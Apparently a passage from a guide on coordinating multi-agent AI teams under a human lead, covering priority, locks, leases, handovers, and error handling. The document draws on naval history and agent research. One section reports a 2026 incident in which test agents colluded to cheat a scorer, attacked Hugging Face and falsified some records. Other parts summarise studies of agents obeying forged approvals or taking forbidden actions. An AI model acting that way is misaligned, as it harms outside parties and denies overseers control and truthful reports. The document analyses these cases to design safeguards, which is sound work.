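A lead can avoid many of these mistakes by having a program manage the locks. The program would lock the schema file when it starts the database agent's task and unlock it when the task ends. It could also make each lock a lease, which expires unless the agent's software renews it, so a crashed agent can't block the others for long.

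A lease can expire while a slow agent is still working, so the program should also check versions, as Cursor's second system did. Suppose the database agent reads version 7 of the schema file and takes out a 15-minute lease. It loses contact, the lease runs out, and the security agent saves version 8. When the database agent tries to save its changes, the program rejects them because they are based on version 7. The database agent then has to read version 8 and redo its edit.

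Cursor's tolerance for clashes makes sense for source code, since agents can work on separate copies and restore earlier versions. The same tolerance would be dangerous for the live users table, where a brief error could lock customers out or corrupt their records. The lead could let agents edit ordinary code without locks but require both a lock and a version check for changes to the schema file or live data.

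## Handling errors by the prioritised agent

The conflict procedure assumes that the prioritised agent's plan is sound but interferes with another agent's work. Sometimes the plan itself is wrong. The security agent has priority for the patch, so the other agents normally follow its direction, and it often knows more about the flaw than they do. But the database agent knows more about the database and may be the only one able to spot a mistake in that part of the plan.

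### Four kinds of error

The lead can give supporting agents a different response for each kind of error.

| What is wrong | Example from the security agent | What the supporting agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is inefficient | It puts the slowest tests first, so the first results arrive an hour late | Complies and comments |
| The plan rests on a false fact | It asks for the new column now because last night's backup worked, but the backup failed | Queries the fact before acting |
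| The plan exceeds the agent's mandate | It tells the release agent to cancel next week's version | Escalates to the lead |
| The plan is harmful or forbidden | It asks the test agent to copy customers' passwords into a shared log | Refuses and tells the lead |

An inefficient plan wastes an hour, and arguing about it may take nearly as long. If supporting agents could insist on a better plan each time, priority would mean very little. The test agent should therefore start the tests in the order it was given and mention once that another order would be quicker, with an estimate of the time saved.

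When the security agent's plan includes a false fact, the database agent should query it, because the security agent would presumably change the plan if it knew the truth. The database agent should send its evidence (the backup log), name the step it is holding back, and carry on with everything else. The security agent can then correct the plan, show that the fact is true after all, or explain why the plan doesn't depend on it. If it just repeats the instruction, it hasn't answered the query, and the database agent should go to the lead.

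When a plan exceeds the security agent's mandate, the release agent asks the lead rather than the security agent, because only the lead can decide how much authority the security agent has. The release agent leaves the version alone until she replies, however long she takes.

The test agent doesn't need anyone's reply before refusing a step. It should name the exact step it refuses and continue with the rest of the patch if it safely can. It shouldn't quietly do a weaker version of the step, since the security agent would then believe the job was done. The lead may be able to authorise some things that the security agent can't, such as running the known attack against the live website, but neither can authorise something like breaking the law.

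Some plans fit two rows. If the database agent is about to delete the old customer table and is relying on a backup that doesn't exist, its plan is based on a false fact and would also cause serious harm. The other agent should then use the stricter response.

### Why priority never widens a mandate

Priority determines whose request comes first among requests the agents are already allowed to make. Before its patch got priority, the security agent had no right to cancel a release, and the lead's directive didn't give it that right. If urgency could create new powers, the agent with the most urgent task could gain any power by claiming that the task required it.

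The danger is greater when the supporting agent has permissions that the prioritised agent lacks. The security agent can't delete tables itself, but if the database agent deletes whatever the security agent tells it to, the security agent in effect has that permission too. Computer security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program misuses its permissions on behalf of a program with fewer. Before deleting a table, the database agent therefore has to check both its own permissions and whether the security agent is entitled to ask for the deletion.

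Emergencies sometimes require more than the original mandate allows. If an attacker is already copying customer records, the security agent may need to take the website offline within minutes. The lead can list such powers in the directive in advance, with the conditions that trigger them. The security agent's wider mandate then comes from the lead, and the other agents can check the list.

### The loss of HMS Victoria

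On 22 June 1893, Britain's Mediterranean Fleet was steaming in two parallel columns towards its anchorage off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon led one column in HMS Victoria, and his deputy, Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, led the other in HMS Camperdown. Tryon ordered both columns to reverse course by turning towards each other.

The columns were 1,200 yards apart. At the rudder setting that standing orders required, each ship needed about 800 yards to turn round, so the two lead ships needed 1,600 yards between them to avoid colliding. To finish 400 yards apart, as Tryon had told his officers he wanted, they needed 2,000. His officers had suggested at least 1,600 yards and he had seemed to agree, but he then signalled for 1,200. Two of them asked whether he meant it, and he curtly confirmed the order.

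Markham couldn't see how to carry out the turn safely, so he delayed the flag signal confirming that he understood. The fleet was heading for the shore, and Tryon asked him by semaphore, "What are you waiting for?" The public rebuke stung Markham, and he ordered his column to turn. He later explained that he had decided Tryon must be planning to circle outside him.

Other officers had doubts too. The Evening Post's *The Naval Disaster* reports that the captain of HMS Nile, the ship behind Victoria, asked for the signal again because he thought the manoeuvre impossible, and hoped to the last that Markham would disobey. On Victoria, Captain Maurice Bourke asked Tryon three times for permission to reverse the engines, and waited until he got it. Camperdown struck Victoria, which capsized about 13 minutes later. The disaster killed 358 men, including Tryon.

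Markham already had written permission to avoid the collision. In a memorandum, Tryon had told his captains that if obeying an order literally would cause a collision, they should avoid the danger and achieve the order's purpose if possible. The South Canterbury Times' *The Victoria Court Martial* reported that Markham testified he had forgotten the memorandum.

The court martial blamed the collision on Tryon's order. It regretted that Markham hadn't asked for an explanation, but said that blaming him for obeying an admiral who was present would be "fatal to the best interests of the service", as reported in the Otago Witness' *The Victoria Disaster*. The Admiralty accepted the verdict but added the criticism that the signal gave Markham no good reason to believe Tryon would circle round him, according to Hansard's *The Loss of the Victoria*. The MP Thomas Gibson Bowles objected that the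 signal ended with "preserving the order of the Fleet", which he thought supported Markham's reading.

In December, Bowles asked the government whether a captain had a duty to disobey an order that would endanger his ship. Hansard records that the minister declined to answer. Captains still had no statement of what to do next time, because the verdict excused obedience while the criticism of Markham implied that he should have acted sooner.

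It is still unclear whether Tryon made a mistake or expected Markham to keep clear of him. Markham couldn't have known either, so his first instinct to query the order was right. But he was wrong to treat Tryon's reply as an answer, because Tryon had pressured him without explaining how two ships could turn in that space.

In 1890, Tryon had ordered the same manoeuvre, and the officer in Markham's position held back his acknowledgement until it was too late to turn. Tryon cancelled the turn and nobody was hurt. This worked because the ships kept going straight unless the officer acknowledged the order. A lead can use the same safeguard by having software block every irreversible step until the supporting agent confirms that it has no open queries. The software can also remind the agent at that moment that it may refuse, since an agent deep into a long task may overlook a rule it read at the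 start, as Markham forgot the memorandum.

The naval officers Lord Charles Beresford and Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby argued afterwards that Markham would have faced a court martial if he had refused, and that nobody would have sympathised because nobody would have known he had prevented a disaster. They concluded that officers must obey unconditionally, but their observation also supports the opposite conclusion, that a superior should judge a refusal by the evidence available at the time. If the lead counts every refusal as a failed task, she'll penalise the agents that prevent accidents.

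### Initiative and unlawful orders in current doctrine

Modern American doctrine gives subordinates more discretion than the court martial did. They must follow lawful orders, but when an order no longer fits the situation, the army expects them to act on their commander's intent and inform him as soon as possible. Tryon intended to bring the fleet to its anchorage in good order. Under this doctrine, Markham could have kept his column on its course, signalled that he couldn't turn safely, and asked for a new order.

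Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to make clear who may accept what level of risk, and quotes a senior officer's distinction between earned trust and "blind trust". Tryon's captains had good reason to trust his seamanship, which made it easier for them to assume he had a solution they couldn't see.

The US *Manual for Courts-Martial* lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a subordinate who disobeys one does so at their own risk. This inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying an unlawful order is no defence if the subordinate knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

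Tryon's order was dangerous but not criminal, so the rule on unlawful orders wouldn't have helped Markham decide what to do. A lead who writes only "refuse anything illegal" also gives supporting agents no guidance on such orders. Most serious mistakes by a prioritised agent will be lawful instructions based on a wrong belief, so supporting agents need a duty to query them.

The test of what a person of ordinary sense would know is also hard to apply to a language model, which may recognise a subtle legal problem and miss an obvious practical one. The lead should list the acts she forbids, such as deleting backups or exposing passwords, and require agents to stop and ask about any other serious harm. She can allow more queries than an admiral could, because agents can usually exchange a question and an answer in seconds, and pausing a database change doesn't carry the danger of delay on a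 ship approaching the shore.

### When an alarm justifies stopping

A supporting agent's objection can also be mistaken. Suppose 5% of the prioritised agent's plans contain a serious error. A supporting agent checks each plan and catches 80% of the errors, but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound plans. Out of 1,000 plans, the results would be as follows.

| | Check raises an alarm | Check finds nothing | Total |
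|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Plan is sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, so after an alarm the chance that the prioritised agent has made an error is about 30%. The agent is still more likely to be right than wrong, but that alone doesn't justify the supporting agent proceeding, because the two possible mistakes may do very different amounts of harm.

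Let E be the cost of carrying out a plan that contains an error, and S the cost of stopping when the plan is sound. After an alarm, proceeding costs 0.296 × E on average and stopping costs 0.704 × S. Stopping is better if

0.296 × E > 0.704 × S, or E > 2.4 × S, approximately.

If a needless stop wastes an hour, the agent should stop whenever an error would waste more than about two hours and 22 minutes. It should therefore comply with an awkward order of tests, which won't waste that much time, but stop before adding a column without a backup, which might waste days. If the check finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 10/865, or about 1.2%, and stopping would make sense only if an error wasted over 85 times as much time as a needless stop.

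The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the prioritised agent is. If only 1% of its plans contain an error, the chance of an error after an alarm is about 7%, and stopping is justified only if an error would do more than 12 times as much harm as a needless stop. This is a good reason to defer to an agent with a good record, but the threshold still has to be compared with the stakes. A needless stop would have meant a reprimand for Markham and another attempt at anchoring, while the error killed hundreds of people, so even a small chance that Tryon was wrong justified Markham in keeping his own column straight.

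A query is often better than either option. Suppose the agent can spend five minutes on a second check that has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. If the second check also raises an alarm, the chance of an error rises from 30% to 77%. If it finds nothing, the chance drops to about 9%. That information is well worth five minutes when an error could waste a day.

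### When the agents share a weakness

The calculation assumes that an error by the prioritised agent doesn't make the supporting agent any less likely to notice it. This is doubtful when both run on the same model. If the model misunderstands how a certain database handles time zones, the security agent may write a faulty plan and the database agent may approve it for the same reason.

Suppose half of the 50 errors come from a weakness that both agents share, and the check catches none of these but still catches 80% of the rest. It now finds 20 errors and misses 30, three times as many as before. After an alarm, the chance of an error is 20/115, or 17%, so stopping makes sense only if an error is more than about 4.8 times as harmful as a needless stop. An agent that still uses the old threshold of 2.4 will stop too often. It will also be overconfident when the check finds nothing, because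 the chance of an error is then 3.4% instead of 1.2%.

Extra checks by copies of the same model don't solve the problem. If the checks were independent, three copies would all miss an error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so fewer than one of the 50 errors would get through. With the shared weakness, about 25 would. If the copies' false alarms were independent, at least one copy would also raise a false alarm on about 257 of the 950 sound plans. The lead would have to use three checks and deal with far more needless stops to catch only five more errors than with one check.

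Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, makes the same point about military agents. One soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, but a flaw in a model can affect every agent that runs on it. Nichols also sees an advantage in this, because someone who finds the flaw can correct it in every copy.

A lead would do better to have an agent on another model check the plan than to add copies of the same agent, although models trained on similar text may still share some weaknesses. An ordinary program is safer for checking facts such as whether a backup succeeded, because it can try to restore the backup instead of judging whether the report sounds plausible.

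### Whether language models challenge a mistaken agent

The calculation also assumes that a supporting agent reports the errors it notices. If it noticed 80% of errors but withheld half of its objections out of deference, it would report only 20 of the 40 it noticed. The other 20 and the ten it missed would get through, for a total of 30, as many as with the shared weakness.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put faulty agents into six existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The four tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating, and judging texts. In each test, they made one agent faulty without telling the others. They either rewrote its role description so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

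Average scores, out of 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that saw several answers to the same problem. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Code scores fell most, by 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 for translation.

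The faulty agent in these tests was mostly a worker, whose errors a leader or a later agent might catch. Huang and colleagues also made a higher-level agent faulty in two of the systems, and this did more damage.

| System | Code score with a faulty worker | Code score with a faulty higher-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| MetaGPT | 26.8 | 22.0 |

In Camel, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. Huang and colleagues found that the second agent struggled to recognise bad instructions because its role was only to follow them. This suggests that a supporting agent needs an explicit instruction to question the prioritised agent.

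Such an instruction recovered most of the performance that a chain of three agents lost to a faulty programmer. The chain scored 76.2 on code when every agent worked properly, and 43.3 when the programmer's role description made it faulty. Telling each agent in its role description that it could challenge the others' results raised the score to 70.7. A separate inspector that corrected messages, used alone, raised it to 74.4, and the two methods together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. When no agent was faulty, permission to challenge lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

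The chain's faulty agent was a programmer, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would challenge a faulty leader equally well. Both models are also long out of date. But the result still gives a lead a measure to try, and it requires only a few extra lines of text.

Huang and colleagues also found that the agents relied too much on what other agents wrote about their work. In one example, the agents noticed an error in some code but accepted the same code after the researchers added a comment claiming that the bug had been corrected. A supporting agent should therefore check the plan or the code itself before it reads the prioritised agent's explanation.

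More recent research suggests that a leader's status makes this worse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) examined how models revise their answers after seeing other agents' answers. Models that started out right were more likely to switch when other agents agreed on a wrong answer than models that started out wrong were when other agents agreed on the right one. Models were also more likely to choose an answer if its source was labelled an authority, whether or not the answer was correct. The paper recommends treating other agents' answers as claims to check, and giving an agent extra weight only if its past accuracy justifies it.

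A priority table may make the test agent more likely to accept the security agent's claims, even if the lead means only that the security agent's task comes first. The lead should add to the directive that priority determines the order of work and is not evidence that a statement is true.

Some recent papers separate kinds of authority that are easy to confuse. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating authority as a single thing, and uses categories from social psychology to study how agents respond to different types. The security agent has authority from its position, because the lead gave it priority, and perhaps also from its expertise. That expertise is a much stronger reason to believe it about the flaw than about the state of the backups.

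The lead could measure deference among her own agents by adapting a test from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Five agents handle a medical case in turn, and the third always gives the same biased recommendation. In some runs, the last two agents also receive text that highlights the third agent's experience and warns that authorities can be wrong. Any consistent difference in errors between these runs and the others is due to that text. The lead could give the database agent the same flawed request from a prioritised agent and from an ordinary one, and count how often it objects to each.

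She should also include false claims of permission. *The Troy Moment* (2026) used forged authorisations, impossible tasks and pressure from the example of other agents to study how agents behave in isolated software-repair tasks. In the running example, the security agent might write that "the lead has approved this" because it misread an old message. The database agent should look for the approval in the lead's own records.

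*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites Anthropic experiments in which groups of agents failed to combine evidence that each held privately, and a prompt setting up a hierarchy made little difference. The directive should therefore require each supporting agent to list any facts that conflict with the plan before work begins, rather than relying on the agent to object.

### Agents that joined an attack in July 2026

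In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

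Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They shared ideas and divided up the work. The attack grew out of this effort, mainly because the agents hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. METR found that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". In the terms of the four cases, the activity was both outside their mandate and harmful.

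Nobody had given any of these agents priority, but one became a major coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its tasks on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a task that originated with it. Some agents also recruited others for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The agents could tell one another to stop, through conventions such as "hold", "veto" and "stop", but they used these to protect shared equipment and avoid disrupting the joint effort. A rule that lets any agent call a halt does little good if the agents apply it only to practical problems.

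The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would inspect how they had obtained their answers. They had inferred this from a published description of the test, and agreeing with one another gave them no new evidence for it. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers they needed, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get around it.

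It is hard to tell how far the agents followed one another and how far they reached the same decision separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Most participants were therefore probably copies of one model with similar problems, and might have reacted in the same way to the same opportunity. However, the agents also said they wanted to help peers, which suggests that they influenced one another too. In either case, the number of agents that agreed was a poor guide to whether they were right.

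The over-90% figure applies to agents already active on the board, where most of the discussion was about cheating, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary supporting agent would obey a harmful instruction. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their questions, and they used AI agents they describe as often unreliable to analyse the very large records. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The other agents continued despite its refusal.

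A lead can draw two rules from this. An agent that refuses should report to her through a channel the other agents can't control, because telling only its peers may change nothing. An agent with an impossible task needs a way to say so without it counting as a failure, so that it has less reason to look for a way round the test.

### Who answers for the error

When Tryon's order sank his ship, the court could decide whether Markham, Bourke and the other officers had done their duty. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues that a commander can pass tasks to agents, but that agents, unlike officers, don't become answerable for how they carry them out. A superior can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails. A commander can withdraw an agent from a mission, but the agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the commander who deployed the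 agents must take responsibility for all the risk, including the risk from instructions that agents gave one another and that no human wrote.

One objection is that it seems unfair to blame a person for a decision she neither made nor could have predicted. Nichols mentions that legal scholars debate whether AI creates this kind of "accountability gap". He answers that commanders can set limits before they deploy agents, such as the conditions for aborting a mission or asking a human. On that view, the lead answers for whether she gave the security agent sensible limits and a working check, even if she couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake. Nichols bases much of his argument on agents he runs at home as a hobby, and admits that nobody audits him, but the argument about answerability doesn't depend on how well those agents perform.

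The lead isn't necessarily the only person responsible. If a fault in the model caused the error, perhaps only its developer can correct it. If the lead's company gave her one afternoon to set up four agents, her managers share the responsibility. Nichols describes three Anthropic evaluations in which a configuration mistake gave models internet access, although they had been told in their prompts that they had none, which led to real-world incidents. Investigators who looked only at what the models did wrong would have missed that mistake.

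Dividing risk between prioritised and supporting agents doesn't move any blame from the lead to the agents. Making the security agent "responsible" for risk to the patch only determines which agent must watch for that risk and may send back a plan because of it. For the same reason, a supporting agent's obedience has less value than an officer's. The court martial could excuse Markham because Tryon's responsibility was clear and the navy needed its officers to obey. If the database agent obeys a disastrous instruction, the lead is still responsible, and she has lost her best chance to prevent the disaster.

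The lead can answer for the agents' decisions only if she can find out what they were. Nichols holds that accountability requires both a commander and an auditable record. Agents' own records may not be enough. Agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the July incident, although all the examples METR found were small. The lead's software should store each instruction, query and refusal where no agent can change it, along with the evidence the agents had at the time. Then, if the database agent refuses to add a column because the backup failed, she can check the backup herself and see whether the refusal was justified.

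## Transferring priority from one agent to another

If the lead investigates a refusal and finds that the security agent was wrong, she may give its priority to another agent. There are three kinds of transfer. In a planned transfer, one phase of a task ends and the next suits a different agent. In a forced transfer, the prioritised agent crashes or drops out of contact. In a withdrawal, the agent is still working, but the lead has judged it unfit.

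### Planned transfers between phases

Amphibious operations need planned transfers of priority because they begin at sea and end on land. One officer commands the ships and another the landing force. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Amphibious Operations* (2019), their superior typically sets up a support relationship between them, and the supported role can shift during the operation. For example, the naval commander might be the supported commander on the voyage and the landing force commander once troops are fighting ashore. The two are equals in planning. If they can't agree on a decision that needs both of them, they refer it to their common superior.

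Individual duties transfer when the work reaches a certain point. Both commanders are responsible for unloading until the operation ends, and an assault doesn't normally end until all the follow-on troops and supplies are ashore. Higher authority may then assign the unloading of later supplies to another organisation.

The lead could divide the patch in the same way. The security agent would have priority while agents write and test it, and the release agent while they install it on the servers. She might make the transfer conditional on all 80 tests passing and the release agent confirming that it has read the handover. If she chose a fixed time instead, such as noon on Tuesday, the release agent might take over a patch that still failed its tests. The security agent keeps priority until both conditions hold, so one of the two always has it. After that, the security agent becomes a supporting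 agent and must stay available for questions.

### Choosing a successor in advance

Armed forces decide in advance, often by rank, who takes over if a commander is killed. When Tryon drowned, Markham took command of the fleet as the next senior officer, even though Markham's ship had just sunk the flagship. Choosing a successor by rank is quick, but it doesn't always select the best person.

Agents have no ranks of this kind, so the lead should name a successor in her directive. The right choice depends on why the first agent stopped. After a computer crash, a second copy of the security agent is ideal because it has the same skills. If she withdrew the agent because it misunderstood the database, a copy would probably make the same mistake, so she needs a different model or a person.

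### Detecting failure with heartbeats and leases

Software commonly detects failure through heartbeats, which are short messages that a running program sends at regular intervals. If an agent's heartbeats stop, a monitoring program treats the agent as failed. Heartbeats can also stop because the agent is slow or its connection is broken, so the monitoring program will sometimes replace an agent that is still working.

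Leases can limit the wait for a successor, as they do for a locked file. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) designed leases for networks in which several computers keep copies of the same file. While one computer holds a lease on the file, no other computer can change it without the holder's permission. If the holder crashes, this delays the others but doesn't corrupt the file. Gray and Cheriton found that terms of about 10 seconds were long enough to be efficient.

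The program that keeps the lead's priority table could grant the security agent priority for 30 seconds at a time, and the agent's software could renew it every 10 seconds. If the agent crashed, the other agents would wait at most 30 seconds before the program could appoint a successor. Granting priority for ten minutes at a time would require fewer renewals, but could leave the patch without a working leader for ten minutes.

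The agent's software has to renew the lease because a language model may spend several minutes on one step. But the software will also keep renewing the lease if the agent is stuck repeating the same steps. The lead therefore needs a separate check on progress, such as an alert if the security agent produces no new code or test results for an hour.

Leases also rely on clocks that closely agree. If the security agent's clock runs slow, the agent may keep acting as leader after the program has given its priority to another agent. A frozen agent can make the same mistake even if its clock is accurate.

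### Numbering each period of leadership

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a method for keeping identical records on several servers. One server acts as leader and sends every change to the others. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader.

*The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a set of slides, describes how a group of servers changes its leader. The leader sends the others regular heartbeats. A server that stops receiving them raises the term number by one and asks the rest for their votes. Each server can vote only once per term, and a candidate needs a majority (three votes in a group of five), so two candidates can't both win the same term. If no candidate wins, the servers try again under a higher term number. Only a server with an up-to-date record can become leader. Servers reject messages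 from earlier terms, and an old leader steps down when it detects a higher term.

The lead can use Raft's numbering without its elections. Each time priority for the patch passes to another agent, the table program raises the patch's term by one. Her agents don't need to hold elections because she already has the authority to choose between them, and they have different skills, whereas Raft's servers are interchangeable. Raft would be useful for the table program, which could run on five servers and keep working if two failed.

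### An old leader wakes up

Suppose the security agent has priority under term 7, with a 30-second lease.

| Second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The security agent's software renews the lease until second 30. |
| 5 | The agent is about to save a change to the login page when its computer freezes. |
| 30 | The lease expires. |
| 31 | The table program records term 8 in the repository, then gives priority to a standby copy. |
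| 38 | The successor fixes the flaw in a different file, under term 8. |
| 45 | The old agent wakes after 40 seconds and sends its change under term 7. |
| 45 | The repository compares 7 with 8 and rejects the change. |

The repository has to make this check because nothing else can make it reliably. The old agent doesn't detect that it froze, and even if it looked at the clock before each save, it might freeze between looking and saving. The table program has a record of term 8, but the change doesn't pass through it. The successor would detect the change only after it had caused damage. A change can also arrive late because of a slow network, even if the agent that sent it never froze.

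A version check wouldn't have caught the problem, because the successor edited a different file and the login page was still the version the old agent had read. Without the term check, the repository would have accepted both fixes, and they might not work together.

The table program must record term 8 in the repository before it appoints the successor. If the repository received the new term only with the successor's first change, at second 38, it would accept a change that the old agent sent at second 35.

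Ordinary repositories don't check terms, so the company would have to add that check to the software through which agents save their work. The test machines, the live database and the installation tool need the same check. The supporting agents' software should also discard instructions that carry an old term, before the model reads them. An agent whose change is rejected should stop, save its work on a branch and tell the successor where to find it.

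### Withdrawing priority from a working agent

Leases don't remove an unfit agent, because its software will keep renewing them. Similarly, *Raft* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2013) assumes that a failed server stops, and doesn't cover one that keeps running and misbehaves. Somebody therefore has to decide that an unfit agent should lose its priority.

Once the lead decides to transfer priority, she can raise the term number without waiting for the lease to expire. She should also cancel the access rights of the agent losing priority. The software should attach the term number to each change, because an agent that wrote its own could claim the new one.

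Supporting agents should be able to request a withdrawal but not impose one. Otherwise, the database agent could remove the security agent just to get its test machines back. Supporting agents can still delay irreversible steps while the lead considers the request.

After a withdrawal, the successor shouldn't assume the existing work is sound. It can start from the last version that passed an independent test and examine every change since. It also has to look for half-finished operations, such as a new column that the old agent filled in for only some customers.

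### What to hand over

A handover for the patch might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Close the flaw before an attacker uses it. |
| State of the work | Version 3 is on the test machines. 60 of the 80 tests have run, and one failed. |
| Open commitments | The database agent is expecting the column's final type by 5 p.m. |
| Reservations | Four test machines until 6 p.m. Nobody else may edit the login code. |
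| Known doubts | Old sample data may have caused the failed test. Nobody has checked. |

The successor should either take on each commitment or tell the affected agent immediately that it won't. If nobody mentions the column, the database agent will keep waiting for an answer from an agent that is no longer in charge.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much a successor agent benefits from information about the previous agent's work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a successor continue from the same files. Some successors received only the files, while others also received the full record of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings.

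Any of these additions reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the type of handover. Success rates rose less. Successors running Qwen, one of the models, solved 46% of cases from the files alone, 51% with either kind of notes and 52% with the full record. Only the full record brought a statistically significant improvement for all three successor models. Successors that had only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond, because the files don't show what that agent had tried. These were fairly small models, so the exact savings may not apply to stronger ones.

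### Why repeated summaries lose information

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied longer chains of handovers using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models tested did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

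Liu then looked for the cause in the ten games where each model had lost most. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, over the last four rounds.

| What the player has | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss, and most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. An observation may make sense only alongside another from a later round, but by then the summaries have often dropped the earlier one. Telling the writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

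The gain from using the full record was smaller across all 56 games (from 3.77 to 4.16), and a game with a short list of rules is much simpler than a software project. Still, using the full record takes little effort, so if priority for the patch passes to a third agent, whoever writes the handover should work from the original logs rather than the second agent's notes.

The successor should not necessarily read all the logs, because models can make more mistakes as their input gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates this effect from the loss of information in a summary. It compares the failures of an agent that starts from a summary with those of one that starts from the full material, then adds back the failures that the shorter text avoided. A summary can therefore leave out something useful and still lead to better work overall. A sensible compromise is to give the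 successor a short note and searchable logs.

### How a requirement turns into a suggestion

A handover can mention a restriction without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in which an action was forbidden until someone approved it. A reviewer correctly identified the missing approval, and another agent then had to act on a handover without seeing the full policy.

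No agent took the forbidden action when the handover stated the restriction directly, but 61% did when it left the approval for someone else to deal with. In one example, the handover described the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but went ahead.

The researchers repaired such handovers by restoring four things: an explicit label saying that the problem blocks the action, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. This cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. In a related test, the label alone stopped them, while stating only what was missing left them at 73%.

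The researchers deliberately weakened many of the handovers, and under the agents' instructions a caveat alone was not a reason to stop, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The fix takes only a few lines. For the patch, the lead could write: "Stop. Do not install until a test restore of the backup succeeds. The database agent runs the restore. Continue testing until then." The software should copy this text word for word into every handover.

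### When the lead is out of reach

The agents may also lose contact with the lead, the only one who can change the order of tasks. Air University's *Command Relationships in JADO* summarises a 2025 thesis on this problem by Major Salvatore Corrado of the US Air Force. (JADO stands for joint all-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces.) Corrado notes that current doctrine doesn't let a supporting commander reprioritise its support across lines of operation. He argues that it should, because an enemy can exploit the delay while a commander waits for permission.

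Corrado does want limits on this freedom. Air University's *JADO Command Philosophy, Distributed Headquarters, and Mission-Type Orders* explains that he would have headquarters set out its intent and boundaries beforehand and grant extra authority only under stated conditions. Forces would also practise using primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. If all of them failed, commanders would use their own judgment until contact returned.

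His argument is persuasive when only one agent has to adapt. Suppose the patch can't proceed until a supplier sends a file that evening, and the lead is on a flight. The test agent has four idle machines reserved for the patch, and it would be wasteful not to let the release use them that afternoon.

Problems arise when several agents reorder their work separately. Suppose the patch is finished, and the release and the migration remain. The release needs the test agent to test the new version and the database agent to leave the schema file alone. The migration needs the test agent to update the sample data and the database agent to change the schema.

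| Test agent puts first | Database agent puts first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | The release goes ahead. |
| Migration | Migration | The migration goes ahead. |
| Migration | Release | Nobody tests the release, and the schema doesn't change. |
| Release | Migration | The schema changes while the test agent is testing the release. |

Each agent might have a good reason for its choice. The test agent may have seen complaints about the old database, while the database agent knows that a customer is waiting for the new version. Together, their choices delay both tasks, but even an outdated table would have let one of them proceed. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower research organisation, argues generally for a single commander, who can keep limited resources working towards one strategy. It doesn't address Corrado's proposal, and it accepts that centralisation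 involves a trade-off.

The lead can get much of the benefit of Corrado's proposal without this risk. If the agents can't reach her but can still reach the table program, a deputy she has named could change the order for all of them at once. An agent that can't reach the table program either should keep to the last order it received. It may lend idle capacity to a lower-ranked task if it can take that capacity back quickly and the loan doesn't interfere with anyone else's work. Raft has a comparable safeguard, since servers cut off from the majority can't elect their own leader.

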